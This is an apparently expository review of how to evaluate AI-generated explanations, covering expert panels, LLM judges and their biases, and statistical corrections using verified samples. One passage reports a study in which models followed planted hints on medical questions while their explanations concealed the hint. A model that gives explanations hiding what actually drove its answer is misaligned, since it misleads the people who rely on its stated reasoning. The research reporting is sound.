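Afolabi and colleagues attribute the moderate agreement among physicians to the subjectivity of what they rated. One doctor might think it appropriate to send a patient with mild chest pain to hospital at once, while another who knows the medicine equally well thinks this would mostly cause needless alarm. Similarly, human-rights lawyers can agree on the facts of a case and still differ on how much evidence is enough to infer a violation.

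A panel should therefore record why its members disagree. If they interpret a criterion differently, the rubric needs revising. If they hold different professional standards, a majority vote produces a usable label but doesn't make the minority wrong, so the office may want to report both views.

Experts can also misjudge what other people find clear. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations*, a 2025 case study, AI-written texts scored lower on communication criteria derived from experts, but lay readers consistently preferred them, apparently for their clear structure and neutral tone.

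Lamb found no such gap on average. The professionals rated the clarity of the AI explanations 4.53 out of 5, and 54 patients rated it 4.58, though the patients saw only five of the ten clinical scenarios. The patients also answered 98.1% of questions about the notes correctly, but they could have found some answers in the original notes, which they had alongside the explanations. Still, a clerk who has read thousands of tax returns may no longer notice that "manual review" is jargon. It is safer to ask experts whether an explanation is true and complete, and to test whether lay readers understand it.

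### Three advocates and 100 explanations

Expert panels are often small because experts' time is expensive. In *Vichara*, Nair and Anish (2026) tested a system that predicts the outcomes of Indian appeals and explains its predictions. Three advocates, each with seven or eight years of experience, rated 25 explanations from each of four language models. GPT-4o mini averaged 4.57 out of 5 for clarity, followed by Mistral-7B with 4.11. Agreement was substantial, with kappas of 0.63 to 0.70. Qwen2.5-7B scored highest on most automatic measures of similarity to reference explanations, but the advocates rated it much lower.

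High agreement doesn't make up for a small number of texts. If the clarity of a model's explanations has a standard deviation of 0.8, and each model's 25 texts are an independent sample, the difference between two averages has a margin of error of about 0.44 points, nearly as large as the gap between the top two models. Reducing this margin would take more texts, since having more advocates read the same ones would hardly help. Nair and Anish call for a larger and more varied evaluation.

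The rubric is a bigger problem for anyone interested in correctness. Besides clarity and usefulness, the advocates rated "linking", which is how well the explanation connected the facts and reasoning to the predicted outcome. GPT-4o mini averaged 4.96 on linking, although about a fifth of its predictions were wrong. If the 25 explanations were typical, about five of them defended a wrong outcome. An average of 4.96 over 75 ratings means the advocates deducted only three points, so those five must also have scored close to 5. Even if the advocates could recognise these mistakes, a coherent argument for the wrong outcome deserved full marks under the rubric.

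### Why experts cannot read faithfulness off the page

Even asking the panel whether an explanation is true would not show whether it is faithful. Afolabi and colleagues showed this with 100 medical exam questions to which they added a hint naming an answer. When the hint was right, the models' accuracy rose from 87–91% to at least 99%. The hint evidently decided some of these answers, but the team's automatic search found no explanation that mentioned it. A physician reading a medically sound explanation for a correct answer would have had no way of knowing that the model had followed the hint.

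When the hint was wrong, the models chose the suggested answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models never did. A physician could catch the wrong answer but would not learn from the explanation why the model gave it.

Experts in language models face the same difficulty. In *XplainLLM* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), three such experts and 50 general users rated 20 explanations of how models answered questions about everyday knowledge. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experts rated accuracy at 0.93 and the users at 0.85. One expert praised the explanations for giving an intuitive understanding of the model's reasoning. But neither group could check from the text alone whether the model had reasoned that way. To test faithfulness, researchers have to intervene on the system, as Afolabi's team did with its hints.

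### Researchers who review their own system

Developers usually read their system's explanations before anyone else does, which is an easy way to find obvious mistakes. In the *XplainLLM* project, reviewers sent inaccurate explanations back for rewriting before the rating study. Ratings collected after such a review apply to the corrected texts, so they may be too high for a system that sends its explanations straight to users.

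Developers are also poor substitutes for an outside panel. They know what an explanation was supposed to say, so they can easily fill in a missing step without noticing. They often recognise their own system's output, and they have an interest in the system's success. Several developers from the same team may agree closely because they share the same knowledge and interest.

A study with outside reviewers can still have problems if one person controls the rest of it. Lamb's reviewers had no part in developing the app, but Lamb wrote the survey, chose the ten explanations from 210 and recruited partly through his own professional network. He also checked the plausibility of the invented medical notes himself, without an independent clinician. Drawing the ten explanations at random would have removed one of these choices without extra work.

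An office can also test the panel by mixing in messages with planted errors. If the clerks catch 16 of 20 false reasons, they probably miss about a fifth of similar errors in real messages. The office can account for this when it uses their ratings to correct a larger set of machine scores. The planted errors should include omissions as well as false statements, because a panel that is good at finding one may miss the other.

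## Language models as judges of explanations

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare explanations. A tax office can use one to score every message when its clerks can't check them all.

An LLM judge can predict how taxpayers would rate a message, or it can decide whether the message is correct. We can test the first use by comparing the judge's scores with taxpayers' ratings, and the second by comparing its decisions with a clerk's check against the file. Success at one is not evidence of success at the other. Suppose a well-written message incorrectly gives a missing income statement as the reason, and taxpayers would rate it 6 out of 7. A judge that predicts their ratings perfectly also gives it a 6, so the office sends out an incorrect message.

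### How to put the question to a judge

*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes two common formats. In direct scoring, the judge gives each explanation a number or a pass or fail. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two explanations. Pairwise comparison can pick up subtler differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly as models are added. Comparing explanations by four models in 200 cases takes 800 scores or 1,200 comparisons, and ten models take 2,000 scores or 9,000 comparisons. A comparison also doesn't show whether either explanation is acceptable, since the judge picks a winner even when both are false.

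A rubric replaces "Is this a good explanation?" with narrower questions, such as whether the message names the reason recorded in the file. People often revise their rubric after seeing how the judge applies it, as did the 15 practitioners who tried the *EvalAssist* tool. Revising is sensible, but someone who revises a rubric until the judge agrees with her on ten examples needs new examples to test how well the rubric works.

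A reference explanation makes correctness easier to judge, because the model only has to compare two texts. But the judge may mark down a true explanation that gives a different reason from the reference. For example, if a missing statement and a staff shortage both contributed to a delay, and the reference mentions only the missing statement, an explanation that cites the staff shortage could fail.

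A persona prompt instructs the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as someone with no technical background. This may help predict opinions, but it makes no sense for judging correctness, because whether an explanation is correct doesn't depend on who reads it.

### The tax-refund judge and its ceiling

Limonad and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 could replace the respondents in their tax-refund survey. For each of the 256 sets of ratings, each model received the explanation, the reference explanation and the respondent's gender, education, taxpayer status, process expertise and digital skills. It gave one score for fidelity and one for interpretability, both from 1 to 7.

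The prompt defined fidelity as how well the text matched the ground truth, a measure of correctness, but the team compared the scores with people's opinions.

For fidelity, the judges' scores correlated with individual ratings at 0.251 (GPT-4o) and 0.221 (Llama). For interpretability, GPT-4o reached 0.132, and the team reports no significant correlation for Llama. These correlations are low, but no judge could have done much better from the text alone. The ratings cover only 12 texts, and such a judge gives each text one score regardless of who read it, so it can't account for differences among readers of the same text.

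The team's other experiment gives an idea of how much variation is left. It trained statistical models to predict ratings from the words in the explanations, and these explained 13.2% of the variation in fidelity and 11.7% in interpretability. With 12 texts, such a model can more or less learn the average rating of each, so the percentages are roughly the share of variation that lies between texts. The highest possible correlation is the square root of that share:

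√0.132 ≈ 0.36 for fidelity

√0.117 ≈ 0.34 for interpretability

Even these ceilings are slightly too high, because some of the differences between the 12 averages are due to chance. After a standard correction, the fidelity ceiling is closer to 0.30.

GPT-4o therefore achieved about 70% of the maximum for fidelity and about 40% for interpretability. A newer model might get closer to the maximum, but it couldn't exceed it without relevant information about the reader. The judges were given traits such as digital skills, which had no detectable effect on the real ratings, but not trust, the strongest covariate. If GPT-4o lowered its scores for people with weak digital skills, the personal details made its predictions worse. Running the same judge without them would show whether this happened.

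An office choosing between models only needs to predict average ratings, not individual ones. If the personal details made little difference to GPT-4o's scores, its correlation with the 12 text averages was about 0.25/0.36, or 0.7. With so few texts, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9.

A simpler rule that gave FLAN-UL2's texts a low score and all the others the same higher score would have done better than GPT-4o. Based on the published averages, its scores would have correlated with individual fidelity ratings at about 0.32. GPT-4o may have distinguished the weakest model from the others without being able to rank the other three. Its average scores for each model would show whether this is so, but the paper doesn't report them.

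Limonad and colleagues call the judge results promising and recommend collecting ratings from about 1,000 people to build a better prediction model. Adding more texts would help more than adding more people, because the model has to predict how readers will react to new explanations and has so far had only 12 examples to learn from.

### XAI-Arena: 32 comparisons from four explanations

In a larger test, *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations of statistical models' predictions, such as that a customer will stay with a phone company. GPT-5.4 responded as a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user, and rated eight qualities from 1 to 7, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. This produced 17,252 sets of ratings.

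To check GPT-5.4's ratings, the team asked 48 people to rate explanations of the prediction for one customer. The rank correlation between people's average ratings and GPT-5.4's was 0.693 across 32 pairs, but these pairs come from only four explanations, each rated on eight qualities. In the main study, GPT-5.4's ratings averaged 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability. If people also rate such explanations higher on clarity than on actionability, the correlation will be high even if GPT-5.4's ratings don't distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

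The correlations for single qualities avoid this problem, but each is based on only four data points. They range from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability. Two random rankings of four things match perfectly one time in 24, so these correlations are very weak evidence.

The check didn't cover the individual personas either, because the team averaged the ratings over all personas before comparing them with people's. GPT-5.4 rated simplicity 1.84 points lower in the end-user persona than in the developer persona, a very large gap. Real end users may well find the explanations harder, but the gap could also come from the model's stereotype of an end user.

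To judge faithfulness, GPT-5.4 had to rate how closely an explanation matched the way a statistical model made its prediction, without being able to inspect the model. The team compared these ratings with the results of a test that removes features in the explanation's order of importance and measures how much the prediction changes. Removing the top features should change the prediction a lot if the explanation is faithful. The correlation was −0.127, so there was no sign that GPT-5.4 could recognise explanations that did well on the test.

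The explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the judge's faithfulness scores, with SHAP scoring highest and LIME lowest. Both are well-known ways of giving each feature a weight, and the prompt named the method. GPT-5.4 was presumably trained on many papers that compare them, so its scores may reflect SHAP's reputation. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues could test this by swapping the method names in the prompt and leaving the numbers unchanged.

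Adding a plot raised the average score for every quality, including faithfulness, even though a plot of the same numbers doesn't reflect the model's reasoning any better than the numbers do.

### When people and judges prefer the same invented reasons

In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) compared 14 judges with 216 people. The explanations were for film recommendations from a system that follows links between films, for example from *Interstellar* to another drama. A language model turned each recommendation into a short text, using different information each time. People and judges rated the texts from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as satisfaction and whether the explanation made the system more transparent.

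| What the writing model was given besides the film | People's average | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the user as a layperson, and the goal of transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| The same, plus the user's viewing history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| The layperson description and the viewing history | 3.50 | 3.47 |
| The viewing history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The path the system actually followed | 3.12 | 2.61 |

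Only the texts in the last row describe how the system found the film, and both people and judges rated them lowest. The texts in the first row came from a model that knew nothing about the user's taste or the path, so it made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. People rated these texts 0.51 points above the ones based on the real path, and the judges rated them 0.94 points above. The judges correctly predicted which of the two people would prefer, but using their ratings to check correctness would have favoured the invented explanations.

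The agreement also depends entirely on the last row, which both groups ranked last. They ordered the other four so differently that the rank correlation among those four is zero, although the differences between them are small, so neither order is very reliable. Wardatzky and colleagues suggest using judges to choose a shortlist for human testing. The data support this for dropping a format that people clearly dislike, but it would have been the wrong format to drop for an office that also cares about faithfulness.

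People and judges both gave longer texts higher ratings, with rank correlations of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for judges. Both also gave higher ratings to texts that were harder to read, with correlations of 0.31 for people and 0.53 for judges. These correlations don't show that either group likes length or difficulty itself, because the texts based on the real path averaged one sentence of about 28 words, and readers may have found them uninformative.

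The judges also showed something like a halo effect. Their ratings of whether the film itself was good and suited the user's taste shouldn't depend on the explanation. But for the same recommendations, the average rating from one judge, DeepSeek, ranged from 1.33 to 3.11 depending on the prompt given to the model that wrote the explanations.

### High agreement that a fixed answer would match

Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, studied explanations of why a computer program fails a test. Twelve people with a software background and three language-model judges marked 24 explanations as pass or fail on four criteria. They report good agreement on the three criteria about causes and next steps, and poor agreement on brevity.

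| Criterion | Average accuracy of judges | Accuracy of always answering "pass" |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| Gives a clear causal chain | 74.3% | 78.1% |
| Suggests usable next steps | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| Is brief | 57.9% | 58.3% |

The last column shows how often people answered "pass", which is also the accuracy of a judge that passes everything. On average, the language models were slightly less accurate than that on all four criteria. One of them, Grok, passed every explanation on next steps. Agreement was higher on the causal criteria than on brevity because people passed nearly all the explanations on the causal criteria. The difference disappears with Cohen's kappa, which is between about −0.02 and 0.16 for every combination of judge and criterion when recalculated from the published shares.

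The sample contained few bad explanations, so this doesn't show that the judges can't recognise them. In the main experiment, many explanations came from models that had seen only part of the evidence, such as the error message without the code. The team then asked the same models to repair the bugs using the explanations. In one set of DeepSeek runs, repairs passed the test 89% of the time with explanations in the top quarter of scores, 34% with those in the bottom quarter, and 50% with no explanation.

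The scores therefore seem to separate very poor explanations from decent ones. But part of the gap probably reflects how hard the bugs were, since a simple bug is easier both to explain and to repair. Comparing good and bad explanations of the same bug would remove this problem.

The main experiment's scores are also hard to reconcile with the human study. In the human study, GPT-5-mini passed its own explanations 84% to 90% of the time on each of the four criteria. In the main experiment, the explanations it wrote from the same kinds of evidence passed an average of only 1.36 of 6 criteria. The human study used 8 of the 12 bugs, but the average would have been above 2 even if explanations of the other four bugs had scored zero. Porbeck and colleagues don't explain the difference.

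Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found less agreement between model judges and people in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, a study of quantised models, which store their parameters with fewer bits so that they need fewer resources to run. They asked 48 people to rate the trustworthiness and coherence of explanations by full and quantised versions of three models. None of the three language-model judges gave ratings that correlated significantly with people's ratings on either quality.

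But each correlation compares averages for only 12 model versions, so it would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant. The highest was 0.507, between DeepSeek-R1's and people's ratings of how trustworthy the written explanations were. Without the one version that both rated lowest, the published averages give a correlation of about −0.25.

DeepSeek-R1 also gave nearly every version close to full marks, averaging 4.86 out of 5, while people's ratings averaged 3.15. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to show differences between versions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the differences in quality were subtle, and that the judges may have relied on surface features such as fluency and length.

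### Giving the judge a task with a known answer

A language model can also test an explanation by using it. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) covers explanations of models that contain many sub-networks and send each piece of text to only a few of them. Each explanation describes in plain words what kind of text a sub-network receives. For instance, one sub-network handles both certain instructions in the C programming language and text about spices and herbs.

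To score an explanation, a second model reads it along with 100 new passages and predicts which ones the sub-network will receive. The researchers know the right answers because they can record which passages the sub-network receives. This task is forward simulation, and the researchers don't ask the second model to rate how clear or convincing the explanation is.

The score is F1, which combines the share of the model's "yes" predictions that are correct with the share of positive passages it finds. The new explanations averaged 0.49 on one of the two models tested. A method based on lists of common words scored 0.30, only slightly better than the 0.26 from always predicting "yes" when 15 of the 100 passages are positive.

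A person might use the same explanation differently than a language model would, so Lasy and colleagues also gave the task to people in a small study. They report that people agreed with the language model about as well as they agreed with each other. The legal study made no such comparison with people. The result supports using a language model to apply an explanation as a person would, but not to predict how satisfied people would be.

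Scores still depend on the details of the test. An earlier method scored above 0.8 in its own evaluation but only 0.38 in this one. The earlier test had equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67, and its instructions allowed looser matches.

A known answer can also serve as a reference explanation. Khan, Kohli and colleagues used 84 small models that other researchers had trained to follow known programs (*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, 2026). An AI system explained what each part of a model did, and two judges compared its explanation with one the team had written from the program.

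Two people also scored a sample of the explanations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.83 for single parts and 0.96 for the whole task, compared with 0.76 and 0.80 between the judges and the people. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that a language model can judge correctness, although the sample covered only 10 of the 84 models. Both the people and the judges were given the right answer, so the result doesn't carry over to a judge that has only the explanation.

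For the tax office, this would mean giving the judging model the case file so that it could check whether the March statement arrived. Without the file, the model, like the taxpayer, has no way to check.

### Position, length and self-preference

Ashktorab and colleagues list position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears, as one of three common biases of LLM judges. Wardatzky and colleagues cite earlier research finding that some judges favour options later in a list.

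Suppose two messages are equally good and the judge picks the first one it sees 70% of the time. If message A always comes first, it will seem to win easily. Evaluators can correct for this by running every comparison in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties. Here, about 58% of pairs would be ties, and the two messages would split the remaining wins equally. The share of contradictions also shows how strong the bias is.

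Length bias is harder to remove because a longer explanation may be more complete. The correlation of 0.51 in the film study could reflect length bias, completeness or both. An office could test for length bias by adding an uninformative sentence to some messages, such as a reminder that it reviews all returns carefully, and checking whether the judge's scores rise. If people's ratings rise too, the judge is predicting their opinions well, but neither score is a good measure of completeness.

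Khan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and others, which found that language models tend to favour their own writing, a bias called self-preference. How much this matters depends on a study's design. In the tax-refund study, GPT-4o and Llama each judged their own explanations alongside competing ones, so the bias could have changed the ranking. In the film study, one of the 14 judges had written all the explanations, so the order would stay the same if it favoured them all equally. The problem doesn't arise in the XAI-Arena study, because none of the explanations came from a language model.

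Khan and colleagues limited self-preference by using two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and keeping the lower score. If GPT-5.4 scores its own explanation too high, a lower score from Gemini replaces it. But both judges were also among the four models being compared. Claude had two outside judges, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini each had one and also judged their own explanations. Gemini led Claude by 0.59 to 0.58 on the description of single parts, so a small advantage from judging itself could have decided the order.

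### What judges are good for

The first argument for LLM judges is cost. XAI-Arena paid 48 people £6.50 each to rate six explanations, or about £1.08 per explanation. At that price, having one person provide each of the 17,252 sets of ratings would have cost nearly £19,000, and one person's ratings are a poor guide to what others think. In the film study, 216 people rated eight explanations each, while the LLM judges produced almost nine million usable ratings.

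That volume allows comparisons that would be impractical with surveys. An office could score every message it sends and notice within a day that a software update has made messages about old debts vaguer. It could try 50 versions of a prompt and show taxpayers messages from only the best three. It could also look for problems in rare cases, such as messages to people with two employers, that a random sample of 200 would probably miss.

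Judges can also be more repeatable than people, though this varies a lot between models. When Wardatzky and colleagues ran each judge five times with a little randomness, three models gave identical ratings more than 70% of the time, but eight did so less than half the time, and one did so only 16% of the time. Turning the randomness off helps, as does using a model that the office can keep its own copy of, because a supplier may change or withdraw a commercial one.

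In the debugging study, DeepSeek was asked 12 times whether each explanation identified the problem. It gave the same answer all 12 times for 92% of explanations, while 12 people were unanimous for only 42%. This consistency doesn't confirm DeepSeek's answers, because the 12 calls repeat one opinion and add almost no evidence beyond the first.

### Why agreement among judges can be a bad sign

Using different models as judges should help more but, as with human raters, only if they make different mistakes. Suppose an office sends a message only if two judges both pass it, and each judge wrongly passes 20 of 100 false messages. The office will send about 4 false messages if the judges' mistakes are independent, but 20 if the judges make the same mistakes.

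The independent judges agree on about 68 of these 100 messages. The identical judges agree on all of them, but they let through five times as many false messages as the independent judges do.

Like the taxpayers, judges usually see the message without the file, and developers train them on much of the same text. In the quantisation study, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B correlated at 0.86 with each other on the trustworthiness of written explanations, although neither correlated reliably with people's ratings. The third judge, Gemma 3, had almost no correlation with either model (0.01 and −0.09), so agreement would have looked excellent if the study had left it out. In the legal study, two judges also agreed closely with each other but hardly at all with the expert.

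XAI-Arena repeated its ratings with Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4 and reported broadly similar patterns. The correlations between judges were 0.71, 0.57 and 0.42 for faithfulness, and 0.67, 0.18 and −0.02 for overall interpretability. The judges agreed more on faithfulness, which none of them could check, than on interpretability. They would show the same pattern if they relied on shared knowledge of which methods have a good reputation.

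A second judge therefore helps most when it has different information from the first. One judge could read the message alone and predict whether taxpayers will find it clear, while another reads it with the case file and looks for false statements and omissions. The office still needs a sample that clerks have checked to find out how many false messages the second judge misses. It can use the same sample to correct that judge's scores for the remaining messages.

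## Adjusting ratings against a known or partly known truth

An office that has some measure of correctness can also use it to adjust readers' ratings. Fahland and colleagues suggest this in the limitations of their business-process study. They say they could have asked participants how correct each explanation was compared with the reference, and then normalised the quality ratings by the answers. They give no formula, and the choice of formula can determine which explanation scores highest.

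### Three formulas and two winners

In this invented dataset, four readers rate message A and four others rate message B. Each reader gives one score from 1 to 7 for correctness and one for quality, listed in the same order.

| Message | Correctness scores | Quality scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 6, 6, 6 | 3, 6, 6, 6 |
| B | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 4, 4, 5, 5 |

The simplest formula subtracts each reader's correctness score from the quality score. Another fits a straight line that predicts quality from correctness across all eight readers:

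predicted quality = 2.70 + 0.48 × correctness

The adjusted score is the residual, or how far the actual quality score lies above or below the line. A third approach compares the messages only within groups of readers who gave similar correctness scores.

| Method | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 5.25 | 4.50 | A |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.50 | B |
| Regression residual | 0.13 | −0.13 | A |
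| Band of readers who scored correctness 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | B |
| Band of readers who scored correctness 6 | 6.00 | 5.00 | A |

Subtracting correctness from quality works only if one point of correctness is worth exactly one point of quality. In these data it is worth about half a point, so subtraction penalises A too heavily for seeming more correct. Subtraction also gives zero both to a message rated 7 for quality and correctness and to a message rated 1 for both.

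Residuals avoid this, but a single line does not show that doubtful readers prefer B and convinced readers prefer A. The bands show this difference, although the groups are very small, with only one reader of A in the lower band. The bands also sort people by an opinion that the message helped to form, which can bias the comparison in the same way as adjusting for trust measured afterwards.

All three methods compare messages as if they were equally correct, but an office rarely wants that comparison. A false message that reads better than most false messages can get a higher residual than a true message of ordinary clarity. Rejecting false messages first and then comparing the quality of the rest would be safer.

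### When perceived correctness has the same halo

A bigger problem is that readers who can't check a message may base both scores on one general impression. Suppose a clerk knows which of three messages are true, but the readers don't:

| Message | Perceived correctness | Perceived quality | Quality minus correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and clearly written | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| False and clearly written | 6 | 6 | 0 |
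| True and clumsily written | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Readers found the first message clearer than the third, and subtraction removes that real difference. It leaves the bias in the ratings, so the false message still ties with the true ones. Residuals would give the same result because all three messages lie on one line.

Participants in the business-process study could see a reference explanation, so their correctness ratings would have had some connection to the truth. But three of the nine fidelity statements are already about whether the explanation is truthful, so normalising fidelity by perceived correctness would partly adjust the score for itself.

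### Counting supported and missing claims

Fahland and colleagues also mention precision and recall, which measure correctness without asking readers for an opinion. For a tax message, a clerk would list its claims and compare them with the file:

precision = claims in the message that the file supports / all claims in the message

recall = relevant facts that the message states / all relevant facts in the file

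Suppose a message makes five claims and the file supports four of them, so its precision is 0.80. If the file contains eight relevant facts and the message states four, its recall is 0.50. A clerk who checks one claim at a time can still make mistakes, but fluent writing is less likely to sway her.

The office needs to measure both precision and recall, because a message containing only "Your return is in manual review" has perfect precision if that is true, but its recall is 1/8, or about 0.13.

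Counting also gives every claim equal weight. If the one unsupported claim is the reason for the delay and the other four are details such as the tax year and filing date, the message scores 0.80 even though the only part the taxpayer cares about is wrong. The office could decide in advance which facts are essential and fail any message that gets one of them wrong. Recall also depends on who lists the relevant facts, since one clerk might include the staff shortage and another might not.

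These counts measure how correct an explanation is about the case. They would measure faithfulness only if the facts came from a reliable record of what made the software hold the return.

Normalising by precision or recall avoids the shared halo but requires many messages, because each message has a single precision score no matter how many people read it. The business-process study had six generated texts and the tax-refund study had 12, too few to estimate reliably how much quality ratings rise with precision.

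### Showing raters a reference explanation

Both studies showed participants a reference explanation beside each generated one, which gave them something to check it against. Fahland and colleagues did this to keep people from relying on incorrect output and to make sure they rated each explanation relative to what they understood to be correct.

But giving raters a reference also changes their task. Someone with two texts side by side can decide whether one is truthful by looking for differences, without understanding either. Limonad and colleagues told their survey participants to evaluate each explanation relative to the reference, so a high rating for fidelity may partly reflect how similar the two texts looked.

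The reference also removes the uncertainty that real users face. A survey participant who has just read the correct reason may find even a muddled message easy to follow, so his rating may overestimate how clear the message would be to the taxpayer, who sees nothing else.

An office could ask participants to rate an explanation twice, before and after it shows them the reference. The first rating is closer to what a taxpayer would give, and the change shows how much that rating depended on claims the participant couldn't check. A simpler option is to show the reference to a random half of the participants.

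Finally, researchers who use a single reference assume that there is one right explanation and that they have found it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an audit of two benchmarks for LLM judges, including items on which two judges both disagreed with the official label. In HaluEval, which labels answers as supported by the evidence or not, the reviewers agreed with the judges on 24 of 26 such items. In JudgeBench, they found no clear winner on 10 of 15, most often because both answers were acceptable.

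Correcting 28 of the 240 HaluEval labels reversed the judges' ranking on three measures of how well their stated probabilities matched the labels. The reviewers belonged to the research team and did not pick items at random, so this error rate overstates how often labels are wrong in general. The reversal still shows that a fairly small share of wrong labels can change a ranking.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that experts can also share an interpretation that another qualified group would reject. It therefore helps to write several acceptable references and count a match with any of them.

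### Correcting an average with a small verified sample

An office that can verify only a few hundred messages can still use them to correct the scores of all the others. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. For an average score, it amounts to

corrected average = average judge score on all items + average of (expert score − judge score) on verified items

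The second term estimates how far the judge is off. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation under the name "difference estimator". The original version averages the judge's scores over the unverified items only, which makes almost no difference when the verified sample is small. With n verified items and N items in total, the standard error is approximately

√(variance of (expert − judge) / n + variance of judge scores / N)

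Suppose an LLM judge scores the correctness of 10,000 tax messages and gives them an average of 5.8 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.0. A clerk checks a random 200 of them against the file. Her scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and average 0.9 points below the judge's scores for the same messages. The differences between the two have a standard deviation of 1.2. The corrected average is 5.8 − 0.9 = 4.9, and its standard error is

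√(1.2²/200 + 1.0²/10,000) ≈ 0.085

| Estimate | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 messages | 5.8 | 5.78 to 5.82 |
| Clerk alone, 200 messages | about 4.9 | plus or minus 0.21 |
| Judge corrected by clerk | 4.9 | 4.73 to 5.07 |

The judge's own interval is the narrowest but is far from the corrected value. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) found the same problem in real machine translation data. Intervals based only on an LLM metric contained the true difference between two systems about 30% of the time, instead of 95%. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those based on the human scores alone.

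The method corrects the average but doesn't identify which messages are wrong. It also corrects towards the clerk's scores, so if she misses a fifth of the false reasons, the corrected average will still be too high.

### How much checking a judge can save

In the example, the clerk would have to check about 308 messages to get the same precision without the judge. The saving depends mainly on the correlation r between judge and expert. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives this formula for the number of expert scores that the combined data are worth:

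effective sample = n / (1 − r² × (1 − n/N))

This formula applies to a refined version from *PPI++* (2023), which gives the judge less weight when its scores are less informative. The basic version can do worse than the expert scores alone if the judge is poor.

In the tax-refund study, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.251 with fidelity ratings, which gives an r² of only 0.063. If an office had 200 human ratings and 9,800 further GPT-4o scores with the same correlation, the combined data would be about as informative as 213 human ratings. By Arawjo's rule of thumb, a judge is worth using if r² is at least 0.4, but not if it is below 0.2.

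Correction also seems to be limited when the judge is no better than the system it judges. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that correction then can't reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. Giving the judge the case file could help, since the judge would then have information that the system writing the messages may not.

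*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing the size of the verified sample. To get a margin of error of 0.1 points in the tax example, the clerk would need to check about 575 messages with the judge's help and 865 without it. At ten minutes per message, using the judge would save her about 48 hours.

The correction can matter even when the judge and expert agree closely. Arawjo used simulated data to compare two versions of an AI system that gives feedback on job interviews. One version wrote more plainly and was truly better by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge favoured long texts and scored it 0.08 points lower than the other. Agreement between the judge and human raters was still 0.83, which most researchers would find reassuring. It was high mostly because of differences between individual texts, while the length bias affected one version more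 than the other.

### Why the verified sample must be representative

The correction assumes that the judge makes the same average error on the verified messages as on the rest. If the clerk checked only messages that taxpayers had complained about, the judge might rate those an average of 2 points too high instead of 0.9. The corrected average would then be 3.8, more than a point too low.

The office should therefore draw the verified messages at random from all the messages it wants to describe. Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system and reports no corrected results below 15. A sample from spring may no longer be representative after a software update in June.

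The office also needs separate messages for improving the judge. If it tunes the judge's prompt on the 200 verified messages, the remaining difference on those messages will be too small, making the correction too weak.

In principle, the taxpayers' own ratings could replace the judge's scores, because the method works with any score that is easy to obtain. But taxpayers who answer surveys are not a random sample, so the result would describe only messages that received a rating. If the ratings have little to do with correctness, using them would also save almost no checking.

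### One verified sample for two systems

When an office compares two systems, verifying messages from only one and applying the correction to both can make the comparison worse than making no correction.

The problem is easiest to see when the judge only passes or fails each message. Its sensitivity is the share of true messages it passes, and its specificity is the share of false messages it fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

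corrected share of true messages = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose system B's false messages are more convincing than system A's, so the judge catches fewer of them:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that are true | 80% | 75% |
| Sensitivity of the judge | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity of the judge | 70% | 40% |
| Messages the judge passes | 78% | 82.5% |
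| Share corrected with the system's own sample | 80% | 75% |
| Share corrected with system A's sample | 80% | 87.5% |

B is truly 5 points worse. The uncorrected judge puts it 4.5 points ahead, and the borrowed correction increases its lead to 7.5 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data from a test of academic knowledge. The formula's denominator, Youden's J, is zero for a judge that can't distinguish true from false. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. A shared correction can then confidently favour the wrong model. Fiedler advises checking J separately for each system before sharing a sample between them.

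Prediction-powered inference usually needs a separate verified sample for each system. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, the method gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

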